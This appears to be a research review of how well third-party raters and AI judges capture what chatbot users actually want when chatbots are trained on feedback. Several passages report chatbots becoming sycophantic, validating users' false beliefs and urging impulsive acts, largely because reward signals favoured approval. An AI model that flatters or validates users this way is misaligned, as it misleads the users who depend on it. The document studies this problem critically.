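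A worker who judges a response to their own prompt doesn't have to guess what a stranger meant, because the label is about the worker's own preference. But the worker may not want an answer. Someone whose job is to make up questions may ask how to descale a kettle without having one to descale, and will never find out whether the answer works. They may also read the answer more patiently than someone who needs it. In one part of Anthropic's project, workers tried to provoke harmful replies and then chose the more harmful of two. Those choices were useful for safety training but didn't express what the workers wanted from a chatbot.

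Users can also judge the answers to their own prompts, by pressing a thumbs-up button or choosing between two responses side by side. These labels come from people with a real purpose and cover the things people actually ask about, but they have problems too. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that the company added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward in an update that it withdrew within days. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that the choices people make in labelling tasks often don't express settled preferences.

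The judge can also be another AI model, which usually compares responses against written principles. It has no wants of its own to report, and if it sees only the prompt, it knows no more about the user than a contractor would. Its judgment of what the user wanted is therefore also an observer label. If developers trained it on earlier raters' choices, it may reflect those raters' leanings.

The size of the error in each arrangement depends on how well a third party can guess what a user wants, which researchers can measure. The order of the arrangements doesn't determine it, because a contractor who reads a whole conversation may understand the user better than a worker with an invented question understands the public.

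### What developers disclose now

It is hard to find out which arrangement a current chatbot depends on. Chalkidis found good documentation for InstructGPT, Anthropic's 2022 project and Llama 2, but very little for the models that followed. Commercial secrecy may explain part of this. Chalkidis also suggests that companies now focus on reasoning and new capabilities, have little new to say about human feedback, and rely more on AI feedback. Meta reported that models generated most of the data used to train Llama 3 after the initial stage.

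The latest documents confirm that human preferences still play a part, but give little detail. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection", safety evaluation and adversarial testing. It also says this later training aims for behaviour that fits the values in Claude's constitution, which Anthropic wrote. It doesn't specify in the card whether the workers judge their own prompts, users' prompts or both.

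Under the EU's AI Act, developers also have to publish a summary of their training data. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "prompts and preference data used during reinforcement learning" and says the company may train on chats that users have rated or agreed to share. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, data that outside suppliers created, and synthetic data from OpenAI's own models. Neither summary identifies who makes the preference judgments. The form for these summaries has headings for crawled pages, licensed material, user data and synthetic data, but none for raters.

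Meta has published a much fuller account of one product. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company trained the models behind AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, through 15 versions. Some annotators read logged conversations, including those of real users, and judged the final response. Others chatted with a character and judged each reply as it came. In both cases they saw the character's description and the conversation so far, which gave them more context than a single prompt provides. They ranked responses by how engaging they were.

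Meta also had signals from the users themselves, but the main reward came from the annotators' rankings. The team trained models to predict five user reactions, such as whether someone carries on chatting within ten minutes. Only two of these, carrying on and giving a thumbs-up, proved reliable enough to use, and the team used them to select training examples. Nie and colleagues explain that user signals stayed noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas the team could control the quality of the rankings.

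This seems a reasonable choice, and unlike OpenAI's researchers in 2022, the team tested the result on users. Seven of the eight models that Meta released after the public launch increased engagement in week-long trials, by up to 19.4% on one measure. Rankings by strangers can therefore help to predict what users do, although the models had also learned from users' reactions. But engagement was the company's goal. A person who chats for longer than they meant to counts as a success in these trials, even though they might say they hadn't got what they wanted.

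### What the raters are for

A rater who misjudges what a user wants has made an error only if the label was meant to record what the user wants. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles annotators can play and argues that developers seldom make clear which one they intend.

In the first, *extension*, annotators stand in for the designers, who don't have time to judge every case. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them freely. It makes sense to hire people who agree with the designers and to check their work against the designers' labels.

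In the second, *evidence*, annotators tell the designers something the designers' own opinion doesn't settle. If it is a fact, such as whether a medication dose is correct, the designers should look for expertise and can treat agreement as a good sign. If it is what a community thinks, such as whether a word is offensive, they need annotators who reflect that community. They should expect disagreement and preserve it, because it is part of what they are trying to measure.

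The third role is *authority*, in which annotators decide the matter because they represent the public, somewhat like a small legislature. A single annotator lacks this authority, but Coyne thinks a group could have it if the developer selected its members at random or to be representative, and agreed to be bound by the result. Removing members because they disagree with the designers would then defeat the purpose of having the group represent the public.

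| Question for the rater | Role | When a stranger's answer is an error |
|---|---|---|
| Would this user prefer the brief answer? | Evidence about one person | When the user would have chosen the other answer |
| Is the medication dose correct? | Evidence about a fact | When the dose is wrong, whatever the user thinks |
| Is this word offensive? | Evidence about a community | When raters don't reflect the community |
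| Should the chatbot sound excited or neutral? | Extension | When the designers would have chosen differently |
| Should it take a side in a political controversy? | Authority | When raters don't represent the public |

The first question applies the evidence role to a single user, and the last four are Coyne's examples. Replacing the user with a rater creates the same problem as with emotion labels only in the first question. For a question about a dose, the user's own opinion would usually be a worse label than the rater's.

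Coyne classifies InstructGPT as extension, and good evidence supports this. Ouyang and colleagues write that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers, since they wrote the instructions and answered the contractors' questions. Applicants who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time were less likely to get the job. On this reading, a contractor who chose the detailed answer was right if the researchers preferred detail.

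But Ouyang and colleagues also say they wanted a model that acts in accordance with users' intentions. Coyne allows that designers may want annotators to track something other than the designers' own taste, and says they should then choose annotators for their ability to track it. If OpenAI's researchers wanted customers to get what they had asked for, they should have compared applicants' choices with those of the customers who wrote the prompts rather than with the researchers' own.

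A company could reply that answer length is a matter of style, and that a reward gap of +0.62 in favour of detail may reflect its decision to offer thorough answers. Coyne argues that developers have something like a property right in how their chatbots talk, which favours extension for style and, to some degree, for helpfulness. This defence works only if the company made that decision. In the kettle example nobody did, and the gap arose because the raters happened to share a tendency to favour detail. Nor could the company then cite the same labels as proof that its users prefer detail. Coyne calls this kind of mismatch misattribution and warns that it can make developers seem less responsible for their systems than they are.

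The authority role doesn't quite fit a user's own request either. Coyne's annotators have authority because they represent other people, but someone with a furred-up kettle seems entitled to decide how long an answer they get without representing anyone. A representative panel has a much better claim to decide questions that affect others, such as whether a chatbot should help with something dangerous.

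Many labelling projects ask for a single overall judgment that mixes these questions. InstructGPT's contractors had to ensure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that an annotator can't tell from this instruction whether to apply company policy, a personal view or the community's standards. The labels then combine several targets in unknown proportions, which may help explain why annotators often disagree.

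Coyne recommends splitting the task into separate questions, each with its own annotators, instructions and checks. This would cost more, and it would not settle how to combine the answers. A pharmacist could judge the dose and the user could judge the length, but the developer would still have to decide which matters more when the pharmacist and the user favour different responses.

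## Can a third party tell what a user wants?

To measure how well raters guess what users want, researchers need both the user's verdict on a response and a rater's guess at that verdict. Few chatbot studies collect both. Some earlier studies that did were on voice assistants and search, where developers wanted to know whether people were satisfied without interrupting them to ask.

### Voice commands and search conversations

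In *Domain-Independent turn-level Dialogue Quality Evaluation via User Satisfaction Estimation*, Bodigutla, Wang and colleagues (2019) at Amazon compared two ways of rating the company's voice assistant, Alexa. They gave eight users 30 goals to achieve by talking to Alexa. For half of the goals, users scored each reply on its own from 1 to 5. For the other half, they scored the whole interaction so far after each reply. Annotators then listened to the recordings and scored the same exchanges.

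Agreement depended heavily on what the annotators had to judge. The scale for single replies ran from 1 (Alexa failed to understand the user's goal) to 5 (Alexa completely satisfied it). The three annotators' scores correlated at 0.94 with each other, and their average correlated at 0.76 with the users' scores. For ratings of the interaction so far, the correlation was only 0.26 among annotators and 0.36 between their average and the users' scores.

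A correlation of 0.76 is high, but unlike most raters, these annotators could hear what the user said next and were told to use it. When a user rephrases a request, that is a strong sign that the last reply failed. The users were also assigned their goals, so they had less of a private purpose for the annotators to misjudge.

Bodigutla and colleagues then trained models on annotators' scores for about 30,500 exchanges. They called the output an estimate of "user satisfaction" and planned to try it as a reward for training dialogue systems. The best model's predictions had a correlation of about 0.79 with the annotators' scores, but their correlation with users' own scores could be much lower.

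People often search for information with purposes that a stranger can't see. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*, Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024) had 51 people bring their own questions to a chat service over 45 days. Human assistants imitating an AI system looked up the answers. Users rated each reply and then the whole conversation from 0 to 4. Outside annotators, working in groups of three, later read conversations and tried to rate them from the user's point of view.

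The median of the three annotators' ratings matched the user's rating of the conversation in 33% of cases, or 62% when the researchers counted "satisfied" and "highly satisfied" as the same answer.

Chu and colleagues then had the annotators reconsider their ratings, look at each other's, and finally meet to settle their differences. Agreement among the annotators became near-perfect, with Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) rising from −0.13 to 0.96, but their exact agreement with the users rose only from 33% to 35%.

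In 33 conversations, the annotators' and the user's ratings were at least two points apart, and in 29 of these the user was less satisfied. The most common reason was the length of the replies, which users found too short in eight conversations and too long in three. Others complained of slow replies, an aggressive tone or outdated information, and eight gave no reason. The annotators could see some of these problems, such as the tone, in the transcript, but they couldn't see how much patience the user had.

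In the kettle example, raters favoured more detail than users wanted. Here, most of the complaints about length came from users who wanted longer answers. A developer can't correct for raters' errors simply by telling them to favour shorter answers, because the direction of the error depends on the service and its users.

### Guessing from a personal profile

Raters might do better if they knew something about the user. In *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, Dong, Hu and Collier (2024) gave GPT-4 descriptions of respondents to a US opinion survey and had it guess which of two answers each person had chosen. On 300 of these questions, they also took the majority vote of three human raters who saw the same kind of profile. The humans were right 63.3% of the time and GPT-4 62.3%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

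Those were opinions on survey questions. Dong and colleagues tested preferences between chatbot responses, using PRISM, a dataset of feedback on chatbot conversations from 1,500 people in 75 countries. GPT-4 guessed these people's preferences correctly 72.8% of the time.

But the profiles seem to have contributed almost nothing to that result. When GPT-4 saw only the least important item in each profile, it was still right about 73% of the time. On the opinion survey, the same cut lowered its accuracy from about 63% to 59%. GPT-4 was probably picking whichever chatbot response most people would prefer. This works fairly often because some responses are better than others, but it fails for users whose taste differs from the majority's.

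### Twenty-one researchers and their reports

The most detailed comparison of users with AI judges concerns "deep research" tools, which search the literature on a question and write a long report. *Language Models Don't Know What You Want* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026) introduces MyScholarQA, a tool that tailors such reports to the reader. It infers a profile of the user's knowledge, style and opinions from papers the user selects. When the user asks a question, it proposes actions, such as adding a section on a topic, and then writes a report that follows the actions the user approves.

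The team first tested MyScholarQA without any users, as most researchers in this field do. They invented users by grouping computer science papers by first author, matched these users with questions from an existing benchmark, and scored the results with an AI judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash. MyScholarQA got the best score on three of five measures of report quality.

The AI judge also preferred actions tailored to the profile over generic ones in 91% to 95% of comparisons. In an earlier trial, five real users liked both kinds at about the same rate, roughly 60%. Five people is a very small sample, but the contrast makes sense because an AI judge can easily see that an action matches a profile, while the user may not want one that does. For example, someone asking about an unfamiliar field may get little from a report built around their old one.

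For the main study, Balepur and colleagues recruited 21 computer science researchers who already used deep research tools, and interviewed each for 90 minutes. Participants brought five papers and three questions of their own. They thought aloud as they corrected their profiles, chose actions and rated the reports. They were satisfied in 73% of their 1,044 judgments. One member of the study team then sorted the reasons for dissatisfaction, and another checked 60 cases and agreed with the sorting in 90% of them.

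The offline tests had missed all nine of the most common problems:

| Output | Problem | Share of complaints about that output |
|---|---|---|
| Profile | Uses terms or details that don't fit the user's field | 27.6% |
| Profile | Takes something true of a few papers as true of the user in general | 17.9% |
| Profile | Presents a convention of the field as a personal trait | 12.8% |
| Profile | Draws a false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" to someone who is Y | 12.2% |
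| Action | Is so specific that the report would leave too much out | 43.8% |
| Action | Strays too far from the question | 23.6% |
| Report | Is too vague to be informative | 38.0% |
| Report | Uses a style or format the user didn't want | 25.3% |
| Report | Ignores part of what an action required | 22.8% |

A careful outsider could catch some of these problems, such as an ignored requirement, but others depend on the user. A report that is too vague for a specialist may suit a newcomer, and nobody can tell whether an action strays from the user's purpose without knowing that purpose. Some less common problems would be even harder to detect from outside. Users disliked some statements in their profiles that were accurate but unimportant to them, and rejected some actions because they didn't trust the tool to carry them out.

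Balepur and colleagues then tested whether AI judges could have predicted these complaints. They matched each item a user had disliked with two items the same user had liked, one chosen at random and one similar in style. Four AI judges guessed whether the user had liked each item, given the material the user had seen, a definition of the problem and six worked examples. None of the four did significantly better than a judge that always answered "liked", which would be right two thirds of the time.

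Despite this result, the judges may still have known something about what users wanted. Suppose a judge sees 100 disliked items and 200 liked ones, correctly flags 50 of the disliked items and wrongly flags 50 of the liked ones. It is right about 200 of the 300, the same as if it had always answered "liked". But the user disliked half of the items it flagged, compared with a third of all the items, so its flags carry some information. The significance test was also strict for a study of this size, and a judge with a small advantage could have failed it.

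These judges were therefore too inaccurate to replace the users, at least with this tool and this group of people. Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that a different prompt, a different judge, or a model trained on more data of this kind might do better. Changing the number of worked examples made little difference.

### Past choices and public votes

A record of someone's past decisions might reveal more than a profile does. He, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *PERSONAJUDGE*, tested this with 32 trained annotators, who made 4,200 choices between pairs of chatbot replies and could answer "neutral". Each annotator reported their own preference, and AI models tried to predict it. The choices don't show what the people who wrote the prompts wanted, because the conversations came from an existing dataset.

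In the researchers' recommended set-up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet saw eight of a person's earlier choices along with their spoken explanations. Its accuracy rose from 48.2% to 58.1% when annotators judged which reply was less harmful, and from 50.0% to 55.8% when they judged which was more helpful. Picking at random among the three answers would be right 33% of the time.

Part of the improvement came from information about the particular person. Averaged over all the set-ups, accuracy was 3 to 4 percentage points lower when the examples came from other annotators. But the method was not better by a statistically significant margin than always guessing each person's most frequent answer, which needs no AI judge.

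A personal judge is most useful when someone disagrees with the majority, which happened on 20% to 23% of items. He and colleagues point out that always siding with the majority would get every one of these items wrong. Their judge got 36% to 37% of them right, barely above the 33% expected from random guessing.

Spoken explanations improved the predictions most, but took roughly five times as long to collect as records of what people clicked and how long they looked at it. Adding the click records often made the predictions worse. This is discouraging for companies, which can easily log clicks but would have to ask people for explanations. The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones might make better use of either kind of record.

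Developers can also learn from the votes that people give each other's posts. In *Too Good to Be Real?*, Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026) collected 1.17 million answers from Reddit and the question-and-answer sites Zhihu and Quora, and ranked the answers to each question by votes. They tested how well AI judges could reproduce these rankings. The average correlation ranged from −0.13 for ChatGPT to 0.18 for Claude, where 0 is chance.

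When the researchers asked AI models to write answers that would attract more votes, the models added claims, evidence and step-by-step reasoning. But the real answers that got more votes tended to have more emotional appeal, more memorable wording and slightly less explicit reasoning.

Vote totals are a poor substitute for the asker's own judgment. They depend on how many people saw an answer, and readers may vote for a good joke that didn't help the asker. The same study's results suggest that votes also differ from people's stated preferences. When 100 annotators compared AI-written answers with real ones, they preferred the AI's answer in 60% of 134 pairs, although they found the real answer more human in 93%. The study is good evidence that AI judges are bad at predicting popularity, but much weaker evidence about whether they can tell what one user wants.

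### Judging for users who don't exist

Much of the research on personalised chatbots has no judgments from real users against which to check those of observers. Balepur and colleagues reviewed 31 papers on personalisation from a leading 2025 language-technology conference. Eighteen used invented users, 17 used AI judges and only two ran studies with real users of the system. When raters or AI judges evaluate a response for an invented user, researchers can measure how much the evaluators agree with each other, but not whether they are right.

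In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) tried to automate "vibe-testing", in which people use a model on their own tasks and judge it by feel. They wrote descriptions of four programmers, from a beginner to an advanced developer. An AI model rewrote standard coding problems in each programmer's voice, and AI judges decided which of two responses that programmer would prefer.

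On the original problems, the judges thought the beginner would prefer GPT-5.1 to the older GPT-4o only 9% of the time, compared with 94% on the rewritten ones.

To check the AI judges, six graduate students made the same kind of comparison. On 24 comparisons with the original problems, the students agreed with each other 94% of the time and with the AI judges 89% of the time. Agreement was lower on eight comparisons with rewritten problems, and Itzhak and colleagues call that part of the check inconclusive. That part matters most because the rewritten problems make the test personal.

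Even the 94% probably overstates how well people agree on such questions. To keep the students' task manageable, the researchers selected shorter responses and cases where at least two AI judges already agreed.

In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Shoaeinaeini, Harrison and Siddique (2026) had AI models play customers booking hotels and restaurants, each with an assigned personality trait. AI judges read pairs of conversations and decided which one the customer would have found more satisfying. The researchers call this "an observer judgment of presumed satisfaction" because nobody with the personality in question rated the conversations.

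Shoaeinaeini and colleagues then had two crowd workers judge each of 175 pairs. The workers agreed with the AI judges 59.0% of the time and with each other 47.4% of the time. Without ties, the figures were 76.3% and 65.1%. The researchers take this as evidence that the AI judges are reliable.

A simpler explanation for why the workers agreed more with the AI judges than with each other is that the judges picked whichever conversation most people favour. Suppose that, for every pair, each worker independently picks the more popular conversation 77.5% of the time and the AI judge always picks it. Two workers will then agree 0.775² + 0.225² = 65.1% of the time, and a worker will agree with the judge 77.5% of the time. Both figures are close to the real ones, so an AI judge could have produced this result without using any information about the customer.

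When the booking system was told that a customer was disagreeable, two of the three AI models tended to adopt a hostile tone. The judges decided, by 68% to 32%, that disagreeable customers would prefer a system that knew nothing of their personality. This result depends heavily on the judges' assumptions about what such customers want. Their guess is sensible, but some blunt people may like blunt replies, and the experiment had no disagreeable customers to ask.

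Agreement in these studies shows that raters share an idea of what a beginner or a disagreeable customer would want, and that an AI judge has learned the same idea. This is useful to a developer who wants to replace human raters with a cheaper judge, but it can't show that the idea is correct. Perfect agreement about the age of computer-generated faces likewise didn't make the ages correct, because the faces belonged to no real people.

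Invented users can also make the task much easier than real ones would. Itzhak and colleagues wrote descriptions that state what each programmer values in a response, so a judge can get part of the answer from the description. Real users rarely list what they value. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4 was right 95% of the time on a set of Reddit posts where one of the two responses openly reflected facts in the profile. They compare this to following instructions rather than to understanding a person's preferences.

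### Where raters can stand in for users

Raters are most reliable when the request makes the goal plain and anyone can see whether the system achieved it. If someone asks Alexa to cancel an appointment and it plays a song, a stranger can tell that the user is dissatisfied. A stranger can also check whether a program runs. Raters judge single replies somewhat better than whole conversations. In the study by Chu and colleagues, annotators initially agreed with users on 68% of replies and 62% of conversations, with the top two grades counted as one.

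Observers' guesses about what a user wants are more likely to be right when they are confident or unanimous. When all three of Chu and colleagues' annotators independently agreed on whether a user was satisfied, the user gave the same answer 91% of the time. When they split two to one, the user sided with the minority 36% of the time. The 91% isn't corrected for chance, so it would be less impressive if most users were satisfied anyway.

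AI judges can also recognise some of their easier cases. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate its certainty from 1 to 100. On PRISM, it was right 91% of the time when its certainty was at least 80, and 70% of the time otherwise. But only 120 of the 991 cases reached that threshold. A developer who kept only those would have good labels for about an eighth of the data, mostly for preferences that were easy to guess.

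Raters do worst when the answer depends on what the user already knows, how much the user is willing to read or what the user plans to do with the response. They also struggle to tell a satisfied user from a delighted one. Chu and colleagues took pairs of conversations from the same user, who had been satisfied with only one, and tried to identify that one from ratings of the individual replies. They were right 86% to 88% of the time using the user's own ratings, but only 65% to 70% of the time using annotators' ratings. The best result with annotators' ratings also used data on when users had continued or ended the conversation.

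Raters' difficulty in judging what a user wants probably matters more as chatbots improve. If two responses are both correct and clearly written, the choice between them depends mainly on the user's knowledge, patience and plans, which raters are worst at guessing.

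## When is the subject's own word the wrong target?

A user's own answer is not always a good training target, even though strangers are often poor judges of what the user feels or wants. People sometimes misjudge themselves, answer questions on which they have no view, change their minds or lie. Each of these is a reason to test self-reports, but anyone who wants to replace them with an observer's judgments must also show that the observer gets the same fact right more often.

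### People who misjudge themselves

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the best-known case against trusting people's accounts of their own minds. They reviewed psychology experiments and concluded that people may have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments and choices. Nisbett and Wilson think that people explain why they took a job or like a friend by asking themselves what a plausible cause would be, and that these explanations are therefore right only when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

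People can also fail to notice that their opinions have changed. In one experiment, participants wrote essays opposing their own views. Those who thought they had done so freely tended to move towards the essay's position. When researchers then asked what they had believed a week earlier, they said they had held the new view all along. A control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately. This is a good reason to ask people what they think now rather than what they used to think. It also casts some doubt on labels that authors give their own posts up to a year after writing them.

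Some of the experiments raise doubts about reports of current feelings too. Researchers showed pictures of snakes to people who feared them, while playing sounds that the participants took for their own heartbeats. The sounds stayed steady, which suggested to the participants that the snakes weren't frightening them. They later went closer to a live boa constrictor than a control group did, but they didn't say they were any less afraid. In most of the studies Nisbett and Wilson reviewed, behaviour or bodily responses likewise changed while reported feelings and motives didn't.

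They take this as evidence that people can change their attitude without knowing it. But the participants could have been just as frightened as before and more willing to approach the snake. A developer who wants to predict how close someone will go to a snake should train on behaviour. If the target is how frightened the person feels, the experiment offers no observer's label that is clearly better than the person's own.

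Critics have objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of a related experiment also found clear evidence that participants had some access to the causes of their judgments.

Even if Nisbett and Wilson are right that people often explain their choices by common sense, raters have no advantage, because they rely on the same common sense. Finding the real cause takes an experiment. A developer who suspects that users choose long answers because they look thorough could vary the length, keep the content fixed and see which answers users pick. The developer may then understand the choice better than the user does, but still needs the user to make it. People's explanations can be useful even when they get the causes wrong. In the PERSONAJUDGE experiment, explanations helped AI models predict the same person's later choices.

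For some personality traits, other people are better judges than the subject. According to Simine Vazire's 2010 self-other knowledge asymmetry model, people should be the best judges of their own traits that are hard to see from outside, such as anxiety. Others should be better at judging traits on which people badly want to look good, such as intelligence. Vazire had 165 people rate themselves, collected ratings from their friends and from strangers, and compared the ratings with the participants' behaviour in laboratory tests. Participants were the best judges of traits related to anxiety, and their friends were the best judges of traits related to intellect. All three groups did about equally well on traits related to extraversion.

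A developer who wants to label how clever someone is shouldn't rely on that person's opinion, and a test would probably be more accurate than either the person or their friends. But the judges who did best on intellect knew the person well, unlike a crowd worker who has read one post. Feelings and wants are more like anxiety than intelligence, because other people can't see them directly. For these, the evidence on self-knowledge supports checking self-reports and asking promptly, but not asking a stranger instead.

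### Preferences that may not exist until someone asks

Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people will answer questions they have no opinion on. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the same thing happens when annotators rate chatbots. Some ratings reflect no preference, and others reflect one that the annotator formed on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. In PRISM, the dataset of feedback on chatbot conversations, one annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions.

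It is less clear how common this is. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 683 pairs of PRISM ratings in which one person had rated very similar material twice, and found that the two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 136 pairs. But in about half of the 136, the chatbot's two replies were different, so the annotator may have liked one better. Only 44 of the 136 had the same prompt, reply and model. The researchers judged that 57% of these 44 reflected no real preference, but they had selected all 44 because the ratings were inconsistent, so the 57% is weak evidence about ratings in general.

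In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 people rated the harm of 150 prompts from 0 (completely benign) to 100 (maximum potential harm). Ghafouri and colleagues report that removing the more inconsistent annotators from this dataset flips the majority judgment on 18.6% of prompts. The more consistent half also gave ratings about 13 points higher on average, so the inconsistency is not random noise that cancels out with more annotators.

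The annotators were judging how harmful a prompt was, though, not saying what they wanted from a chatbot. Nobody rated a prompt twice, so "inconsistent" doesn't mean that they changed their answer to the same question. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and compared how much each person's ratings varied within a theme with how much they varied within random groups of prompts that the same person had rated.

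This measure is questionable because Li, Mire and colleagues deliberately chose prompts that range from harmless to dangerous. A careful annotator who distinguishes safe questions about self-harm from dangerous ones will give varied ratings within that theme, while someone who rates everything on the subject as harmful will look more consistent. That might also be why the "consistent" annotators seemed stricter.

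The size of the effect is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues simulated panels of five annotators. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels from the more consistent half reversed the majority on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half on 11. Seventeen out of 150 is 11.3%, so the 18.6% figure must either be based on fewer than 150 prompts or count both groups together. The majorities were also unusually easy to reverse, because Li, Mire and colleagues aimed to take 64% of the prompts from the middle three of 11 levels of harm.

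The dataset contains better evidence on how much wording matters. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts that they considered equivalent. When an annotator rated both prompts in a pair, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a very similar request. Most judgments are therefore fairly steady, but a minority depend heavily on wording.

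Other evidence suggests that the ratings aren't arbitrary. Li, Mire and colleagues found that AI models predicted a person's harm ratings significantly better when tailored to that person. If people had made up their answers from nothing, the models would have had little to learn about them. Some of the improvement may have come from learning how strict each person was in general, but even that is a stable difference between people.

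When someone has no preference, a rater can't improve on their answer, because there is nothing to guess correctly. The sensible remedy is to ask the same person twice. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items in between. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 labelling budget. This would not detect annotators who understand the question differently, because one who always treats "helpful" as "informative" and another who always treats it as "comforting" would both answer consistently.

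Training data can also record a weak preference as weak. If a user picks the brief answer in three sessions out of four, the reward model should learn a gap of ln(0.75 ÷ 0.25), or about 1.1, in favour of brevity. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this approach for people who weigh real considerations differently from one occasion to the next, but not where the variation comes from wording or the order of the options. They leave open whether filtering or weighting annotators by consistency would improve a reward model.

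Paid annotators may be more prone to this problem than users. Someone asking how to remove limescale from their kettle probably cares more about the answer than a worker cares about the twentieth greeting they rate that day. If so, preferences are missing partly because the people asked had no reason to form one, and the remedy is to ask people who do.

### Approval now and regret later

People can also have a clear preference and later wish they had chosen differently. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for exchanges with Anthropic's chatbot Claude that might leave users with false beliefs, with value judgments that weren't really their own, or with actions that didn't express their values. They call this disempowerment potential. A typical case is a user who repeatedly asks Claude what to say to a romantic partner and sends the replies word for word.

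The researchers sampled more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Users gave a thumbs-up more often to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential than to rated conversations overall. This held for all three kinds, and the pattern was similar across subject areas.

The results were more mixed when the conversation contained signs that the harm had happened. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs still gave more thumbs-up than average. Users who seemed to have acted against their values, or to have taken on judgments that weren't theirs, gave far fewer. In a separate sample of 1.5 million conversations from December 2025, some people who had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted later wrote things like "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". Most of those who had adopted false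 beliefs expressed no regret and kept believing them.

Another AI model, Claude Opus 4.5, decided which conversations to flag. It was also an observer, with only the transcript to infer from when judging whether an exchange might distort someone's beliefs or values. Sharma and colleagues report that over 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's. But the scale has only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a model that rated mild cases as moderate would pass this check and still flag the wrong conversations.

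A user who asks for a finished message may also be delegating on purpose, as people do when they ask a lawyer to write a letter. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their findings could reflect a robust desire to defer. The ratings from users who acted against their values are low partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify those users. Few people come back to tell a chatbot that they regret taking its advice. The model found signs that users had acted against their values in only 0.018% of the December conversations, which the researchers regard as a likely lower bound.

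In the cases of regret, the user later contradicts their own thumbs-up. Both judgments are self-reports, so the conflict gives the developer a reason to ask again later. The timing of the question affects which preference is recorded, just as the timing of an emotion rating determines which feeling is recorded. Suppose 70% of users prefer a chatbot that writes their breakup message to one that helps them write their own, but only 40% still do a week later. A reward model trained on the immediate choices would score the ready-made message 0.85 higher, while one trained on the later choices would score it 0.41 lower.

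A user may falsely believe that the police are secretly following them. Whether they are being followed is not a first-person fact, so the user's satisfaction with a reply that confirms the belief is not evidence that it is true. An informed observer should decide whether the reply is accurate, even if the user never regrets believing it.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an update to its GPT-4o model made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI said the model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company believes an extra reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together with other changes, weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. It isn't certain how much each change contributed.

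Before the launch, OpenAI gave the update to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response, finished releasing the update on April 25 and began a full rollback three days later. It now says that launching was the wrong call and that the testers had noticed something important.

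This is the best case for observers so far, because the testers noticed a problem that didn't show up in the users' ratings. But they were judging whether the model behaved as OpenAI wanted, not guessing what any particular user wanted, and OpenAI's published guidelines explicitly discourage sycophancy. OpenAI's account also doesn't include later ratings from the users who had liked the update, so it doesn't show that those users came to dislike it.

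OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. Long-term satisfaction is still the user's own judgment, made later. The company also promised to take its testers' impressions more seriously. The two remedies are compatible, since testers can warn of problems before a launch and users can say afterwards how it turned out.

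People's choices reward flattery only some of the time. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used an AI grader to score how far chatbot responses validated the user's claims in three human preference datasets. In Chatbot Arena, where real users vote between two responses, the winning response was more validating in 28.4% of comparisons and less validating in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. The gap was 10.6 points in Anthropic's early data, where crowd workers judged responses as if they had written the requests, and 1.5 points in a dataset with annotators from five countries.

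The preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user's claim was true. The main exception was moral or interpersonal claims that an AI grader labelled invalid. For these, the gap in favour of validation was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, compared with 3.4 in Anthropic's data and −2.3 in the five-country data. Real users may find it harder than annotators to reward a response that tells them they have behaved badly. But the three datasets contain different prompts and responses, so who was judging may not explain the difference. The AI grader also often had much less information than the user about what had happened.

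People seeking emotional support might welcome agreement that does them no good. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.6 answer about 3,000 Reddit posts by people who were venting or asking for advice. It answered each post in three ways: in its default style, as a friend, and as a therapist. The replies it wrote as a friend agreed with the poster's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than those it wrote as a therapist, and less often offered another way of seeing the situation.

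Untrained raters found the friend's and the therapist's replies about equally helpful, at 2.87 and 2.78 on a scale from 0 to 4. They also often missed it when a reply endorsed the writer's view of events. Two clinically trained raters independently marked the same 30 instances of endorsement, but a majority of the untrained raters spotted only 18 of them. Endorsement was hard for the trained raters to identify too, and their agreement on it had a kappa of only 0.40.

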